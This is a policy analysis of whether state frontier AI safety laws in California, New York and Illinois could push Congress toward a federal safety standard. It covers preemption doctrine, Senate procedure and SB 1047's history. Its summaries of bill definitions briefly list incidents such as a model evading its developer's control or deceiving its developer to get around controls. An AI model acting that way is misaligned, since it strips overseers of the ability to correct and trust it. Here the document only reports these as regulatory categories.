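# State AI laws as a way to force a federal safety standard for frontier AI

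## Federal preemption and frontier safety laws: the basic terms

Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence in the United States, and the states have moved first on the most capable models. Between September 2025 and September 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no equivalent. Some advocates, legislators and companies expected the state laws to lead to a federal one. They reasoned that a company facing several state regimes would ask Congress to displace them with a single national law, and that legislators who cared about safety could demand binding federal duties in return. Whether such a bargain is possible depends on what the state laws require, how federal law displaces state law, and how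 many votes a bill needs in the Senate.

### What a frontier safety law makes a developer do

Most of these laws and bills start from a threshold of 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs over a whole training run. Many add a financial threshold and put heavier duties on companies above it. Utah's HB 286, a bill that died in the state senate in 2026, set its financial threshold at earnings of $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

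Frontier safety laws address catastrophic risk, which each statute defines for itself. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving help, not otherwise public, with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes discriminatory hiring programs and ordinary deepfakes, which states address through other laws.

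The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In this document, the company states which levels of risk it treats as dangerous and how it tests for them. It also explains how it protects the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) from theft, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Requiring the company to follow the framework matters as much as requiring it to publish one, because a government can then enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary policy.

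The framework covers the whole company, while a transparency report covers one model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish the report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report describes the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if disclosed.

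Under incident reporting, developers tell the government after something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act lists unauthorized access to the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls when no test was set up to provoke this. Utah's bill gave developers 15 days to report.

Whistleblower protection shields employees who disclose what a company leaves out of its reports. California's SB 53, the first of the frontier laws to be enacted, includes this protection alongside its publication and reporting duties (Center Forward, 2026). The Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue. The FRONTIER Act had no whistleblower protection when it reached the House, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report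 a violation.

An outside audit can mean two things. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what its own framework promises. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses, judges whether the measures themselves are adequate. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance audit every year by following it. The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of large developers and add an IVO review for the largest.

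Apart from IVO review, these duties mostly require a company to disclose information and keep its commitments. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) similarly described the frontier bills then before three state legislatures as transparency and whistleblower measures without new substantive rules. They noted an exception, a clause in New York's bill that would have barred releases posing "unreasonable" risks.

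### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides preemption into two kinds. In express preemption, the text of the federal law states which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

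The reach of an express preemption clause depends on its wording. A clause against state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones removes a stricter state rule even where a company could easily obey both. Drafters then add savings clauses, which list the state laws that Congress means to leave alone. AI bills often save "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that experts agree on very little about that phrase beyond its core meaning, a law that doesn't single out AI. SB 53 does single out AI companies, so this exemption probably wouldn't protect it. A state also can't count on a judge to read a vague clause in its favor. Courts long presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly showed that purpose, but in 2016 the Supreme Court stopped applying the presumption to express clauses.

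Conflict preemption is a form of implied preemption, so it can apply even when a federal statute has no preemption clause. It applies when a company cannot comply with both laws, for example if a federal statute required it to keep an incident report secret and a state statute required it to publish the same report. It also applies when the company could obey both but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, for instance because Congress meant the federal rule as an upper limit. A federal frontier law that never mentioned the states could therefore still override parts of their statutes. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued at a December 2026 panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct clashes (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as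 States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Courts also infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as in nuclear safety. Lawyers call this field preemption. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that one congressional proposal, built around voluntary best practices, would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems a stretch, because voluntary advice is hard to describe as a pervasive scheme. Bullock (2025) observes in *AI Federalism* that even the Atomic Energy Act left many state laws on nuclear plants standing.

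All these routes begin with a statute, or with a regulation that an agency issued under one. An executive order is only an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him, so President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 against state AI laws repealed none of them. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order did not claim to. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), the Constitution gives a president no such power over state AI rules, and Congress has not delegated it. A president can direct the Justice Department to sue states and direct agencies to look for grants they can withhold, which may deter a legislature from passing a bill. But to displace an existing statute, he needs a court, an agency with authority from Congress, or Congress itself.

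### Four designs and one audit rule

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. A federal law could preempt that rule or leave it in place, depending on how Congress writes the law.

Under bare preemption, the audit rule is void and the developer owes no comparable federal duty. A moratorium has the same effect for a fixed period, during which the rule may remain law but the state cannot enforce it. The leading example is the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the House and Senate texts would curb state design, documentation and performance requirements for frontier models while Congress had no framework of its own. According to Bullock, the provision would have removed nearly all targeted state AI regulation without replacing it.

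Congress has blocked state regulation while reducing federal regulation before, in narrower areas. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services and cut federal rules on the same matters. It left state law on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else in place. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress typically supplies a federal replacement when it preempts state law. They read Supreme Court precedent as forbidding Congress to ban state legislation unless the federal scheme also regulates private actors. It is hard to tell how serious an obstacle that would be for an AI moratorium, because the airline law survived even though it mostly removed federal duties.

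Ceiling preemption creates a federal duty and makes it the maximum. If a state required an audit every year and Congress required one every two years, a developer would owe only the federal audit, because the state's stricter rule would be preempted. Federal law on medical devices works similarly, barring states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones. Companies have a single set of rules to follow, but the public's protection depends on how strict Congress makes the federal standard, and it can be weak. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred state labeling rules and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard.

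Under floor preemption, the federal audit every two years would apply in every state, and the annual state rule would survive because it is more protective. Federal law would override a state rule that required an audit only every five years. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recommends a floor and offers the Clean Air Act as a model. For cars, however, Congress went further than a floor in 1967, overriding state rules on vehicle pollution and letting only California seek a waiver, so manufacturers faced two standards instead of fifty.

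A pure floor for AI would contain no such limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raised the industry's concern that a floor might leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who decides which law is "more protective". It isn't obvious, for example, whether a yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses is more protective than an audit every two years by a licensed body.

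Under one-to-one preemption, federal law preempts state law only on the subjects it regulates. Bullock proposes a match "close to 1:1" between what Congress regulates and what it displaces. If Congress enacted only whistleblower protection and transparency duties, it would displace state laws on those two subjects but leave the state's annual audit rule in force. If Congress added an audit duty, the state would lose its own audit rule, even a stricter one, unless the clause also worked as a floor. One-to-one preemption can therefore set either a floor or a ceiling within each subject. The FRONTIER Act's original text was close to one-to-one with a ceiling, since it barred new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which the bill also covers. In November 2026 Rep. Trahan proposed turning that clause into a floor.

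Any of these designs can include an end date. An earlier House draft, from June 2026, would have preempted state regulation of AI model development for only three years.

### The Senate's 60 votes, and two ways around a separate bill

A bill needs a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can block a vote on most legislation by keeping the debate open. This is the filibuster, and ending it takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since the fight over frontier laws began. In November 2025 Bullock counted seven Democrats whose votes Republicans would need. After the 2026 midterm elections Democrats expect a majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That leaves them at least four votes short, and President Trump can veto what they pass. Because of the 60-vote rule, a majority that wants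 preemption needs votes from the minority party, which could ask for federal safety duties in return.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority, so the majority party doesn't need votes from the minority. Its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. Republicans tried to use reconciliation to pass the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Sen. Ted Cruz linked the moratorium to federal broadband grants and, according to the Center for American Progress, tightened the link after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

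Reconciliation's budget rule makes it easier to pass preemption alone than to pair it with federal safety duties. Congress can make grant money conditional on a state's laws, but a duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor barely affects the federal budget and would probably not qualify. A majority that uses reconciliation doesn't need the other party's votes, so it doesn't have to offer safety duties in return, and it would have trouble including those duties even if it wanted to.

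The other way is a must-pass bill, especially the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats it as a bill it has to finish every year, so members try to attach provisions that would struggle to pass alone. The defense bill still needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but a senator who dislikes one provision has to hold up the whole bill to stop it, unless negotiators drop the provision first. Preemption stayed out of the defense bill in December 2025 despite heavy pressure from the White House and the technology industry, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. A year later, lawmakers were trying to add limits on AI chip sales to China to the next defense bill, and this time both the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House were in favor.

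## The theory: how state laws were meant to produce a federal standard, and who held it

The bargain rests on a comparison of costs. A company that expects no regulation has little reason to accept federal safety duties, but one that faces several state laws may find a single federal law cheaper, even with duties in it. The theory has five steps:

1. States pass frontier laws that are expensive to follow, or that differ enough to be expensive together.
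2. Industry tries to stop these laws in the state capitals and fails.
3. Industry asks Congress for one federal rule to displace them.
4. Congress does not pass bare preemption, because the bill needs votes from senators who want safety duties.
5. Industry accepts a safety floor as the price of those votes.

People who favor preemption have themselves made the case for the third and fourth steps. O'Bagy, writing for the technology trade group TechNet, called on Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier labs and models. She quoted two Democratic governors, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who had complained about state-by-state rules. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state AI laws will take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The fifth step doesn't follow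 from the other four, though, because companies that need 60 votes and dislike the terms can decide to live with the state laws instead.

### The argument in environmental law

Legal scholars developed this argument for pollution law long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian asked why Congress passed strict environmental statutes when environmental groups still had little organized presence in Washington. Part of their answer was that some well-organized industries, which had opposed regulation at every level, came to want federal law once they faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. Campaigners only have to win in a few states to create that situation, so a company that sells nationwide has to defeat them in every state or get Congress to override the state laws.

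DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, applied the idea to climate policy. They describe states as "incremental catalysts" of federal law, and call it "defensive preemption" when an industry's fear of state rules leads to federal ceilings. This matters for AI because a company acting defensively wants a limit on how strict regulation can be. Where that limit is set depends on who else is negotiating. In the climate case, DeShazo and Freeman describe an increasingly concerned industry lobby and a disappointed environmental lobby, and call the point where the two meet the "regulatory sweet spot". Agreement that Congress should act doesn't settle which policy instrument it should use. They argue that this choice depends partly on a separate struggle over which companies carry the burden.

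Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress treated earlier technologies and found that federal regulation is most likely when advocates of regulation can compromise with an industry "more afraid of multiplying state requirements than any single federal rule". The industry also has to sell into a national market, where the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. The best time for federal regulation is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before states have become attached to them. One strict state may be enough to alarm companies, but mainly when other states look ready to copy it.

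AI development meets the condition about markets fairly well. Training a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and the product is much the same in every state. In September 2025, however, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought conflicts between state laws on model development were plausible but had not yet happened. The analogy with pollution law is also weaker because a developer can publish one safety framework and use it wherever a state requires one, while a carmaker can't cheaply build a different car for every state. State frontier laws create an expense like the carmaker's if their requirements conflict, or if they restrict the model itself, as New York's proposed bar on releases with "unreasonable" risks would have done.

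Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, challenges the environmental history behind the theory by attributing federal standards to the states' own interests. On his account, older and heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation, and federal minimum standards on air pollution helped them compete by binding less developed states too. If he is right, a federal floor can come from regulating states that want their rivals under the same rules, even if industry never asks for one. This explanation fits AI poorly, since a frontier law in one large state can already reach developers wherever they train their models. But it is a reason not to assume that companies threatened by state laws caused the federal environmental statutes.

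### The developer's choice as an inequality

Let C_f be what the safety floor costs a developer, and C_s the expected cost of state laws, including laws not yet passed. Let p be the chance that industry gets bare preemption if it refuses the floor. Let L be the cost of fighting on, which includes lobbying, campaign spending, bad publicity and years of uncertainty about the rules.

A developer that refuses the floor pays L in any case. With probability p it then owes nothing more, and with probability 1 − p it bears the state laws. It accepts the floor when

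C_f < (1 − p)C_s + L

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose C_s = 100, C_f = 60 and L = 5. If the developer sees a 30 percent chance of bare preemption, refusing costs it 0.7 × 100 + 5 = 75 on average, so it accepts the floor, which costs 60. If it sees a 60 percent chance, refusing costs 45 on average, so it keeps fighting. The developer accepts only if p, the chance of bare preemption, is below 0.45.

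Now suppose C_s = 20, C_f = 40 and L = 5. Refusing the floor costs the developer at most 25, when there is no chance of bare preemption. Accepting it costs 40, so the developer rejects the floor at every value of p.

As the second example shows, a developer will never accept a floor that costs more than C_s + L, because p can't fall below zero. State laws that cost developers little can therefore force only a federal law that also costs them little, unless the fight itself is very expensive. A state legislature that wants this process to produce a demanding federal law has to pass, or credibly threaten to pass, demanding state laws.

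This is a problem for people who oppose preemption on the ground that state laws are no great burden. Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, wrote that the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all managed under local rules. That is a sensible reason to leave the states alone, but it also implies a low C_s, which leaves the states with little to bargain with.

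How much state laws differ matters as much as how many there are. If a developer had to comply separately with three laws that cost 30 each, the total would be 90. With C_f = 60 and L = 5, the developer would accept the floor if p is below about 0.39. If the laws were similar enough for one framework and one reporting system to satisfy all three, the total might be 35. Refusing would then cost at most 40, which is less than C_f, so the developer would turn down the same floor.

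The inequality also applies only if accepting the floor removes the state laws. Under floor preemption, the stricter ones survive. If they cost the developer another 30 in the first example, its cost under the deal rises from 60 to 90, and it accepts only if p is below 0.15. The added cost would be smaller if the same audit satisfied both governments. Letting stricter state laws survive makes a bill attractive to safety advocates but can remove much of the industry's reason to want it.

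Treating "the developer" as one actor is also a simplification. A company that already publishes a thorough framework has a lower C_f than one that would have to write its first. Investors and trade groups have their own costs, and some of them can spend enough to change p for everybody. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC tied to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran a $10 million, three-week campaign for preemption in late 2025. Over the same weeks, he wrote in *The Night Before Preemption*, the major developers said very little in public.

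### What the safety side has to get

A deal needs the support of people who want protection from catastrophic risk, and for them the federal floor has to be worth more than the state powers they give up. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, stated nearly the same condition in June 2026, when he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call (2026) quoted him rejecting a House draft, the Great American AI Act, because its preemption failed that test.

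Federal duties can be worth more than state duties with similar wording. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wrote that federal agencies have far more expertise and money than any state, and that the House draft would let them set minimum standards for the documents companies publish. Under California's SB 53, a developer can comply with a framework that covers the required topics but says very little, and Bullock gives xAI as an example. He therefore considered one-to-one preemption a "very reasonable compromise", and expected most of the AI safety community to support or at least tolerate it. Because the draft's preemption is broader than that, he judged the bill harmful on balance as written.

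The state powers given up in a preemption deal would include the power to pass future laws, which is hard to value. A broad deal would also trade away state laws on subjects such as child safety and jobs in return for duties on catastrophic risk. Groups concerned with those subjects have worked alongside frontier safety advocates against preemption. Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety advocates would lose support within this coalition even if they only showed willingness to negotiate and the deal then failed.

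The chance of bare preemption, p, also affects advocates, but in the opposite direction. They give up less by trading away state laws if Congress is likely to override them anyway, so they can ask for more when p is low. Leicht used this reasoning in autumn 2025 when he said that writing SB 53 into federal law would be too small an offer. He thought the risk of losing SB 53 was too low for its supporters to give anything up to keep it.

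To continue the first example, suppose advocates value the state powers at 80 on their own scale and the floor at 50. Ignoring their own costs of fighting, they accept if (1 − p) × 80 is less than 50, which means p is above 0.375. The developer accepts if p is below 0.45. Both therefore accept only if p is in the narrow range between 0.375 and 0.45, and they also have to roughly agree on what p is. If developers think they have a 60 percent chance of winning and advocates think the developers' chance is 20 percent, each side prefers to fight. Leicht thought something like this was happening, and that both camps were wrong to believe they could win.

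### Pressure, template and bargaining chip

A state law can contribute to a federal standard in three ways, which people often fail to distinguish. The leverage theory depends on two of them.

A state law puts pressure on companies by raising C_s, the cost state laws impose on them, or by making them fear that other states will add to that cost. The law's policy content hardly matters for this purpose, so a badly designed law could put more pressure on industry than a good one.

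As a template, a state law gives Congress text to copy and some evidence that companies can work with it. According to Bullock, some of the transparency provisions in the draft of the Great American AI Act came almost word for word from SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, describes the states as test beds whose results could become a blueprint for Congress. It also compares bills and finds that the ones that became law were modest, close to what companies already did. Because a template like that asks for little change, industry can easily accept it, but it also exerts little pressure.

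Negotiators in Washington can use a state law as a bargaining chip by offering to give it up. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention that states may also legislate to strengthen their own position when they seek changes to federal rules or exemptions from them. In practice, different people pass the law and bargain with it. California legislators can pass SB 53 but have no vote in Congress, and members of Congress can trade it away without California's consent. State legislators also can't promise industry that they will stop passing AI laws.

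State laws can serve as a template for a federal standard and as pressure on Congress to pass one, but these roles can conflict. In *The State of State AI Law* (July 2025), Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that very different state laws could create the patchwork that companies feared, while similar ones could lay the groundwork for harmonized standards. The more the laws differ, the stronger the pressure on Congress, but the less obvious it is which text to adopt.

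By 2026 OpenAI was openly working to make state AI laws converge. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, called the plan "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported in May 2026 that he wanted several large states to mirror one another to create a national standard in practice. He expected states like California to regulate regardless of what the company did, and said the only question was what kind of regulation they would choose. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a federal framework would still be best, and that matching state laws should make one easier to write.

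Lehane took his plan from data privacy, where technology lobbyists won near-identical laws in many states and Congress never passed a federal one. Once state laws match and companies can accept them, the companies have less reason to seek a federal law. Lehane's strategy could therefore lead to a federal standard, but it could just as well remove the need for one. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, a Fortune commentary from August 2026, described the states as heading for a de facto national standard and treated fear of a future patchwork as no reason for delay.

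Terms.Law (2026) describes a different approach by Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and then backed stronger bills in other states so that each new law could exceed the one before. That would raise C_s for everyone, including Anthropic. Terms.Law attributes to the company the theory that successive state laws raise standards across the whole field without Congress having to act.

### Who stated which version

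The clearest statements of the theory that state frontier AI laws could force Congress to act come from analysts and from people who wanted preemption. The people who worked for those laws did not all say they had that goal.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins came closest to describing the whole chain. They covered both the historical pattern and the motive, writing that when gridlock makes national action implausible, state legislators may step in, "perhaps with the goal of forcing federal intervention". They offered this as an account of how federalism works and didn't recommend it as a plan. Instead, they recommended some first federal steps on model development, perhaps starting with transparency.

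Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, also proposed a trade that autumn, but he started from wanting Congress to stop state overregulation, which he considered a serious risk. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed a federal law that would bar certain state AI laws for three years, namely those on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosure and mental health. In return, developers with large research budgets would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, and developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. These duties would stay in force after the three years ended.

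Ball told developers that this transparency was about "as modest a cost to bear" as they could hope for in exchange for preemption of state laws. His argument expresses the inequality with a very low C_f, since most frontier developers already wrote such documents. He did not praise the state laws as leverage.

Leicht then argued for the bargain from a position closer to safety advocates. He proposed trading fairly broad preemption for narrow but strong frontier rules, including at least light pre-deployment testing or some regulation of developers as companies. He didn't think time favored the safety side, because delay could stop preemption without ever producing a frontier law. Public anger about AI was growing, but it was about jobs and children, and he saw no reason why groups focused on those subjects would use their influence to address catastrophic risk.

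Bullock gave a more cautious version of the theory on November 24, 2025. He wrote that after the first moratorium failed, a new one would probably need substantive federal policy attached to it, and that people who had waited years for such policy should see an opportunity. He also said the most likely result was nothing at all. Bullock wanted preemption to reach only as far as the new federal duties, while Leicht wanted it to reach further. That disagreement returned in 2026, when Congress had text to debate.

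The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports preemption, was open to a similar trade. Its *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* suggested that Congress could address model safety and transparency in the same law that displaced state rules. The institute treated this as an option, not as something industry had to accept in return for preemption.

The people who wrote and campaigned for the state laws mostly defended them on other grounds. State Sen. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter California bill that failed in 2024. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, he argued that when Congress preempts state laws, it usually creates a comprehensive federal scheme, and that people could then fight over what the scheme should contain. He was arguing against preempting state laws without a federal replacement, and did not say there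 that he had passed SB 53 to bring one about.

Nathan Calvin and Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on SB 53, valued what state laws do directly. Calvin told the same magazine that SB 53 mattered because a US jurisdiction had for the first time clearly treated catastrophic risk as worth acting on. Billen opposed the 2025 moratorium in a statement published by Encode, arguing that it would leave people exposed to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud.

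Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, appears mainly as a critic of the terms of federal preemption. Roll Call reported that the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026 urging Rep. Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), the group objected to the breadth of the preemption. An organization can take that position because it wants a better federal deal or because it wants the states left alone.

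Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, backed SB 53. Their support for these laws doesn't show that either held the leverage theory. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer described a different hope among state legislators, that their laws would protect their own citizens and perhaps become national standards while Congress did nothing.

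Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, rejects the trade more directly. He wants a federal floor on existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, with the states free to go further. *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* argues that variety among states is useful in itself, because several legislatures working in parallel will try more ideas than one regulator would. Someone with that view would not want to give up this variety, even in exchange for a good federal floor.

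A law passed purely to protect Californians burdens a developer as much as one passed to provoke Congress, so these differences in motive don't weaken the pressure. They do affect the last step, replacing state laws with a federal standard, because people who value a state law for itself will demand major concessions before giving it up, or refuse to give it up at all.

### Whether state laws would provoke bare preemption

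The obvious objection from the start was that a state law might frighten industry into seeking preemption with no safety duties in return. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium cited SB 1047, by then vetoed, as an example of what states might impose on the whole country. In terms of the inequality, the objection is that stricter state laws raise p as well as C_s. In the first illustrative case, with p at 0.4, refusing the floor costs the developer 65 and accepting it costs 60, so the developer accepts. If stricter state laws raise C_s to 150 but also provoke a campaign that raises p to 0.7, refusing costs only 50, so the developer stops negotiating.

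The standard reply is the Senate's 60-vote rule, which Center for American Progress (2025) expected to apply to most revived versions of the moratorium. Leicht went further in November 2025, writing that broad and empty preemption was not going to happen and that even operatives on the industry side were conceding this. If they were right, state laws could raise C_s considerably without changing p much.

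However, the 60-vote rule only guarantees that the majority has to offer something, not that the offer will include safety duties for frontier developers. When Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against a compromise on the moratorium in mid-2025, she wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework first, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A senator with her priorities could accept preemption in exchange for child safety rules and leave frontier developers with no new federal duties. For frontier laws, that would still be bare preemption, even if it passed with 70 votes. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a 2026 LessWrong post, found it somewhat reassuring that the White House apparently recognized that a few child safety rules would not be enough to pass a ban on state laws. It still rejected the White House proposal, because the proposal overrode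 state laws on the most important subjects and put "essentially nothing" in their place.

Congress could also enact frontier duties too weak to have much effect. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak standard can work like a moratorium. The Senate's 60-vote rule gives the minority party a chance to block such a bill. Whether it does depends on how much its senators know and care about frontier safety, and a state law has limited influence over either.

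## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the developers' call for federal rules

California nearly enacted a demanding frontier AI law in 2024. State Sen. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February, and Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it as the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI, which the bill targeted, said it wanted frontier rules to come from the federal government, as the leverage theory predicts. But a company can say this either because it would accept binding federal duties or because it expects Congress to do nothing.

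### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Critics called these thresholds too rigid. The final text partly addressed this criticism by requiring a state agency to update the computing figures every year from 2027, but the agency could not have switched to another measure, such as a model's performance on tests.

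Before training a model, a developer would have had to put protections in place against its theft, including by sophisticated attackers. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a frontier AI framework, and then follow it. By the time training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

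Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

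From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

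The attorney general could sue for damages and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum would be $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one.

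These provisions threatened developers more than a disclosure law would have. SB 1047 added a duty of reasonable care, and a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies building similarly powerful models. A weak protocol would have counted against the developer even if the developer had followed it fully. The audit was also broader than an ordinary compliance audit because it covered reasonable care. The ban on risky releases could have delayed a model's release after the developer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it.

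SB 1047 went further than the EU AI Act by mandating a shutdown power and placing duties on computing providers. CSIS reports that legislators negotiating the Act never considered either measure. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

### What the opponents wanted instead

In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It said that states that tried to handle weapons risks themselves would compete with federal agencies for a small number of experts. OpenAI was content for states to pass laws on hiring bias and deepfakes and to help build data centers.

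The letter mentioned "bills to regulate frontier AI models" in Congress and named three that OpenAI supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body. The CREATE AI Act was about access to research computing, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act was about training workers. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model, publish a framework or delay a release. The letter also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which a later president could revoke, and to companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which nobody could enforce.

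The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a similar argument, saying the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Other opponents objected to the bill's substance. A joint letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024) said the "fundamental problem" was that SB 1047 regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. A federal version would have had the same problem. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. That complaint is about strictness and, on its own, gives no reason to prefer an equally strict federal rule.

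Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that later helped fund the campaign for preemption, also fought the bill. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener named the firm, several Stanford professors and the large technology companies among the most vocal opponents he had met.

Senior California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In an August 15 letter, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five others in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

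Lofgren had already explained her objections in an August 7 letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties, and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while discrimination and deepfakes were already hurting people. She also feared that liability would stop companies from releasing open models, and that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off. The last objection is weak against the final text. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and a company that hosts a model can already cut off its customers.

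In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that a state should defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered, although they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption. They suggested preventing AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. However, they liked the bill's whistleblower protections, public reporting and plan for a public computing cluster.

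The leverage theory depends on members of Congress holding out for safety duties. In 2024, prominent Democrats who might have done so wanted to stop a state safety law instead. Most of Lofgren's objections would have applied to the same duties in a federal bill. The support for whistleblower protection and reporting suggests she and Eshoo might have accepted a federal disclosure law, which would have been a much smaller concession from industry.

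### "Ideally, Congress would handle this"

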